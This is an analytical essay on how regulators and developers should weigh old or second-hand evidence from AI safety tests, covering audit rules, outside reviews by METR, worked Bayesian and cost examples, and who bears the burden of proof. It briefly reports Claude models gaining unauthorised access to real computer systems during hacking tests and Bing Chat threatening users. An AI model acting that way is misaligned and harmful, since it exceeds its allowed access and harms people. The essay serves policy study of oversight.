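In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are settled.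 Those standards could require companies to date their tests and state which version they tested, which would give auditors something definite to check.

The table compares the three sets of rules with the most specific requirements.

| Question | EU code | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old may the evidence be? | No limit for a test; reports on the most capable models updated every six months, with exceptions | No limit for a test; a report every three to six months, with a coverage date at most 30 days before publication | No limit for a test; framework reviewed yearly |
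| What forces a new assessment? | Anything that materially undermines the safety argument | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | A new or substantially modified frontier model requires a new report |
| What must the company record about the tested version? | Versions on the market, their safeguards and instructions, test methods and sample outputs | Test results and safeguards for each model covered | A summary of risk assessments and their results |
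| What must it do about errors? | Update the report and log the reason if the assessment was materially inaccurate | Report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described, generally in a later report | No set procedure, but a ban on materially false or misleading statements |

None of the three requires a company to tell people who have reused a wrong result that it is wrong. For example, no one would have to notify the volunteer whose leaderboard still shows 15% for Tern 4.

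### How practice compares with the rules

Anthropic's record is the easiest to check, partly because the company publishes more than its policy requires. Its August report used all of the new 30-day allowance between coverage date and publication. The company published it on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

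Anthropic disclosed in the report that for eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters. The report also gave a less favourable safety verdict than the February report. The policy requires Anthropic to report departures from the safeguards it has described, which led to the disclosure about the filters. But for most of those eleven months, outsiders relying on its account of the filters would have had incomplete information.

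Outside review has also led to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the February report's section on automated research, one of the original text and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR kept both versions available and described the differences between them, so readers can see which objections the changes answered.

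Thorough reviews take long enough that companies can release new models before they are finished. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the August report's coverage date. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and it released Fable 5.2 four days later. The threshold finding is still useful, because if the July models may have crossed it, more capable successors probably have too, but the low-risk finding can't be extended to the newer models in the same way.

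Reviewers also depend on the company for access:

- For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.
- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't check most of the reasons for them.
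- Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods. METR had ten days, but it described its work as a preliminary assessment and other evaluators may have had longer, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the code. METR's review was still limited as outside evidence, because most of the scores came from Anthropic, whose model METR was assessing.

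Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether those conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not asked for one for the August report and thought it should next time.

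The rules in the table require companies to keep or report various kinds of evidence, but none sets a deadline for reading the transcripts of a test, so a company can keep a complete record and still miss what is in it. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

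Practice can also be stricter than the written rules. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Nine months earlier, it had dropped language from its policy implying it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, though a later revision made clear that it remained free to pause. A voluntary pause can prevent as much harm as a required one, but outsiders can't predict from the policy when the company will pause again.

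## How should a decision-maker weigh old or second-hand evidence?

Company policies and laws rarely limit how old a test result may be, so anyone who relies on an old result has to judge what it still supports. A result too old to show that a model is safe may still be a good reason to test it again.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Decision-makers use evidence about AI models in four main ways. They screen for models that deserve attention, choose what to test first, raise alarms, and rule out dangers. Raising an alarm means taking a precaution, such as a stricter filter, before anyone has proved that a danger exists. Ruling out a danger means concluding that a model lacks an ability and leaving out safeguards for that reason. The table gives a proposed standard, not an established one, for which evidence is good enough for each use.

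| Evidence | Screening | Choosing tests | Raising an alarm | Ruling out a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Yes | Partly: it shows which models are strong, but not at what | No | No |
| Old leaderboard | For older models only | Yes | After a check of the original result | No |
| Machine summary | Yes | Yes | After a check of the original result | No |
| Sound test of an earlier model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that model had the ability | No |
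| Comparison with a model already assessed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new model scores clearly higher | Only if the new model is clearly weaker and the earlier assessment still holds |
| Direct test of the current version, with strong elicitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the conditions tested and for a limited time |

AI developers already match tests to purposes in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three methods its member companies use. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already assessed. A bottleneck assessment tests for one ability, such as laboratory skill, that experts think attackers need but lack. A threat simulation has novices, or the model itself, attempt a safe version of a large part of an attack. A relative assessment takes little effort and is often enough for a model far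 below the level of concern. Near that level, a small gain on a benchmark could mean real progress towards a dangerous ability, so the Forum recommends closer tests. It also advises companies to err towards testing too many models, because missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test.

Anthropic used a comparison of this kind in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It argued that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly. The comparison would have been weak without those tests, because a model that is no more capable overall can still be more capable at one dangerous task.

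Old results are most useful for deciding what to test next. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 theoretical model of such testing, recommends dividing effort between tests of the most severe abilities and tests close to what the best models can currently do. Old scores help identify the second group. They are less reliable as an early warning. Many company policies assume that a milder "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the dangerous ability may arrive before the next scheduled test, or at the same time as its precursor, so an old finding that the precursor was missing gives little assurance that the dangerous ability is still absent.

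### Why ruling out a danger takes the best evidence

One successful attack is enough to justify concern, but ruling out a danger requires a claim about every method an attacker might find for as long as people can use the model.

*Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who rely on a model's inability to do harm must show a large margin of safety, because later additions to the model can make it more dangerous. If Tern 4 had been unable to recognise a security flaw, giving it a debugger would probably not have made it a skilled attacker, and an eight-month-old test might still be reassuring. But Tern 4 exploited 15% of the flaws, so it had no such margin.

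The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating some results as valid only for a limited time, because outsiders often find better ways to use a model soon after its release. Tests can also become outdated, and a new score on a test built for earlier models may be weak evidence about the limits of a stronger one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* states that, as far as its reviewers knew, the newest automated test for that threshold dated from a system card of 28 May.

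The kind of danger also matters. For misuse, testers only have to consider abilities that people could draw out of a model. But Barnett and Thiergart note that a model acting on its own might use abilities no tester had found.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly if the testers had limited time or access. They also report that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold, so they added safeguards as a precaution, without claiming to have proved that the danger was real.

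### How much is an old clean result worth?

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test finds no sign of the ability 10% of the time if the ability is present and 95% of the time if it is absent. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would have the ability and 800 would not.

If the company tests the current model:

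1. Of the 200 models with the ability, 20 get a clean result (200 × 0.10).
2. Of the 800 without it, 760 get a clean result (800 × 0.95).
3. The chance that a model with a clean result has the ability is 20 ÷ 780, or about 3%.

Now suppose the clean result comes from an earlier version, and there is a 50% chance that it applies to the current model. If it doesn't apply, the test had a 95% chance of coming out clean whether or not the current model has the ability.

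1. The result applies to 100 of the 200 models with the ability, and 10 of those come out clean. It doesn't apply to the other 100, and 95 of those come out clean. The total is 105.
2. Of the 800 models without the ability, 760 come out clean either way.
3. The chance that a model with a clean result has the ability is 105 ÷ 865, or about 12%.

The same calculation in the form of Bayes' rule, where 0.525 is the average of 0.10 and 0.95, is

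P(ability | clean) = (0.20 × 0.525) ÷ (0.20 × 0.525 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12

The old result has some value, since it lowers the chance from 20% to 12%. But even a little doubt about whether the result applies matters. The remaining chance is 2.6% if the company is certain that it applies, and 4.6% if the company is 90% sure. Nobody can measure exactly how likely an old result is to apply. Two reasonable people might put it at 30% and 70%, which would leave chances of 15% and 9%, both well above 3%.

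An old alarming result loses much less of its value as evidence than an old clean one. With the same numbers, a current test that detects the ability raises the probability that the model has it from 20% to 82% (180 of 220 models). If there is only an even chance that the result applies to the current model, the probability still rises to 70% (95 of 135). A test that has nothing to do with the current model will usually come out clean, so it rarely raises an alarm by accident.

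An analyst who mistakes three copies of the old clean result for independent tests would calculate a chance of 4% instead of 12%.

### Adding the costs

Whether 12% is too high depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose releasing a model with the ability would cause $100 million of harm on average, and delaying a harmless one would cost $5 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. A re-test costs $200,000, including the short wait for results. The table gives the average cost of each choice.

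| Choice | After a clean test of the current model | After a clean test of an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Release | $2.6 million | $12.1 million |
| Delay | $4.9 million | $4.4 million |
| Re-test, and release only if clean | $2.8 million, if the repeat makes the same errors | $1.6 million |

The company should release the model if the clean result is current, but re-test it if the result is old. Of 1,000 models with an old clean result, about 121 have the ability. The new test would miss 12 of these, at an average cost of $1.2 million per model tested. It would also wrongly delay 44 harmless models, which adds $0.2 million, and the test itself costs another $0.2 million. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. If they tend to miss the same models, the average cost could reach about $2.7 million, which is still less than the cost of delay.

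If the company must choose between release and delay, release is cheaper only when the chance of the ability is below 4.8% (5 ÷ 105). If a wrong release would cost $1 billion, that limit falls to 0.5%, and even the clean test of the current model would not be enough to justify release. The company would need more evidence or safeguards that work even if the model has the ability.

A company that counts only its own losses will set the limit too high, because much of the harm from a wrong release may fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure and note that no established mechanism checks developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release.

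### A procedure for three common sources

Before looking at a source, decision-makers should write down the claim their decision depends on, how they mean to use it, and what result would change their minds. The table covers the next steps.

| | Index | Machine summary | Old leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ask | Does any test in it measure this danger? Which version of the index is it? | Which sources did the software use, and how many separate tests do they describe? | Who ran the test, when, on which version, and with how many attempts? |
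| When to open the primary record | A safety limit applies to one of the tests in the index | The decision depends on a number or on the word "cannot" | The score could change the decision |
| When to re-test | No test in the index measures the danger | The summary is reassuring, but the original test used an earlier version | The score is reassuring, but the model, its tools or its safeguards have changed |
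| When to go ahead without a re-test | The index only decides which models to examine next | The summary only helps to find sources | The score is alarming and the precaution is cheap |

A decision-maker may need help to check the primary record, because some of it may not be public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A decision-maker without that access can rely on an outside reviewer who has it, or treat the claim as unconfirmed.

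When a re-test is impossible or would take too long, the decision-maker should choose the option that is easiest to reverse and set a date to review the choice. For example, a developer can first release a model to a small group. Publishing a model for anyone to download is irreversible, so that decision needs the strongest evidence.

Suppose the minister in the invented case has received the memo and must decide whether government departments may use Tern 4 without extra monitoring. Because the memo contains the word "cannot", an official checks its sources and finds only the March test, which can't rule out the danger. The official asks Tern Labs to run the 120 programs on the current version with the debugger, and the departments use the model with the extra monitoring until the result arrives.

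### How much evidence should a new rule need?

Governments face the same problem when they write rules for a whole industry. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in abilities could leave society unprepared. The 2026 edition describes the same dilemma and, like the first, doesn't recommend a policy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that early precautions are more likely to backfire, but argues that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable for severe harms. It defers some other risks until researchers know more about the abilities involved.

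Casper and colleagues argue that whether to act or wait depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a food law might ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, much as a food law might require nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one. California and New York have since passed laws on some of the same subjects.

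They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study harms more when they are easy to measure. A disaster that has never happened also leaves no data, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US regulators, discusses a related danger, information capture, in which companies gain control over rules through the volume and complexity of the information they supply.

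One target of this criticism is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues. They call for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal" policy, as quoted by Casper and colleagues. They also call for a registry, evaluations, incident reports and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain that the article gives regulators no specific role in these measures, that its milestones are too vague to act on, and that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

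Supporters of evidence-based policy have since become more specific about how governments can generate evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards, require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They share the worry that industries can use uncertainty to delay regulation. The two sides are now close on process rules, but they still differ on how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model and whether that proof must show that AI adds to the risks from existing technology.

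Casper and colleagues think process rules impose little burden, especially on large developers that have already promised to do much of the work. But a rule can produce paperwork without useful evidence, and US public law has several examples of this.

### What public law adds

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US law already authorises federal agencies to keep evaluating the AI systems they use. A 1993 law requires agencies to set goals and report on their performance. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of their important programmes. Purchasing rules let them demand prototypes, trials and continuing proof of quality. These laws cover agencies' own use of AI, so they don't govern whether a company may release a model.

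Ho and colleagues propose matching the evaluation of an AI project to its stakes. Every project would report yearly on its performance, many would also have continuing quality checks, and the most important would undergo a trial with a control group. Benchmarks, red-teaming, impact assessments and audits have no control group, so they can't show what difference a system makes. In Colorado, a randomised trial tested an AI assistant for staff who process benefit claims. The staff liked it, but the trial didn't find that it saved them time, so an agency that relied on user surveys would have bought it for the wrong reason.

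Agencies have made little use of these powers. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, and none appeared in its evaluation plan for 2025. The department also reported beating every target for a system that flags suspicious travellers and cargo, but none of the targets concerned accuracy or false alarms. Ho and colleagues accept that evaluation can become "compliance theater", and want agencies to have independent access to data, enforceable rights to test, and penalties for vendors that refuse. The most detailed federal requirements for evaluating AI come from executive guidance, which a new administration can withdraw.

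### Who should have to prove what?

These positions place the burden of proof on different people:

| View | Who has to show what |
|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Developers must document and assess their systems even if nobody has proved a danger; governments need a careful weighing of costs and benefits before limiting what developers may do |
| Supporters of a high evidence standard | Whoever proposes a highly committal restriction must show that the risk justifies it |
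| Ho and colleagues | The vendor must show that its system meets the contract's standards, both at purchase and during use |
| Safety before release, an approach in some of the frameworks described in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* | The developer must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it |

The choice of decision rule matters most when the evidence is old. In the worked example, a clean test of the current model left a 3% chance that it had a dangerous ability, and an alarming test left an 82% chance. Most rules would allow release in the first case and block it in the second. An old clean result left a 12% chance. The model would then be released if an official had to prove that the danger was more likely than not, but blocked if the developer had to show that the chance was below 4.8%.

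The developer should usually bear the burden of proving that a model can't do something dangerous, because it has the logs and can re-test most cheaply. Tern Labs, for example, can run its 120 programs on the current model for $360. An official who had to prove the danger would first need Tern Labs' permission to test the model with its cyber filter switched off. No test can prove that an ability is completely absent, so the standard of proof has to be achievable. A regulator could set the test conditions and the acceptable level of risk in advance, and ask for more proof where a mistake would be worse or harder to undo.
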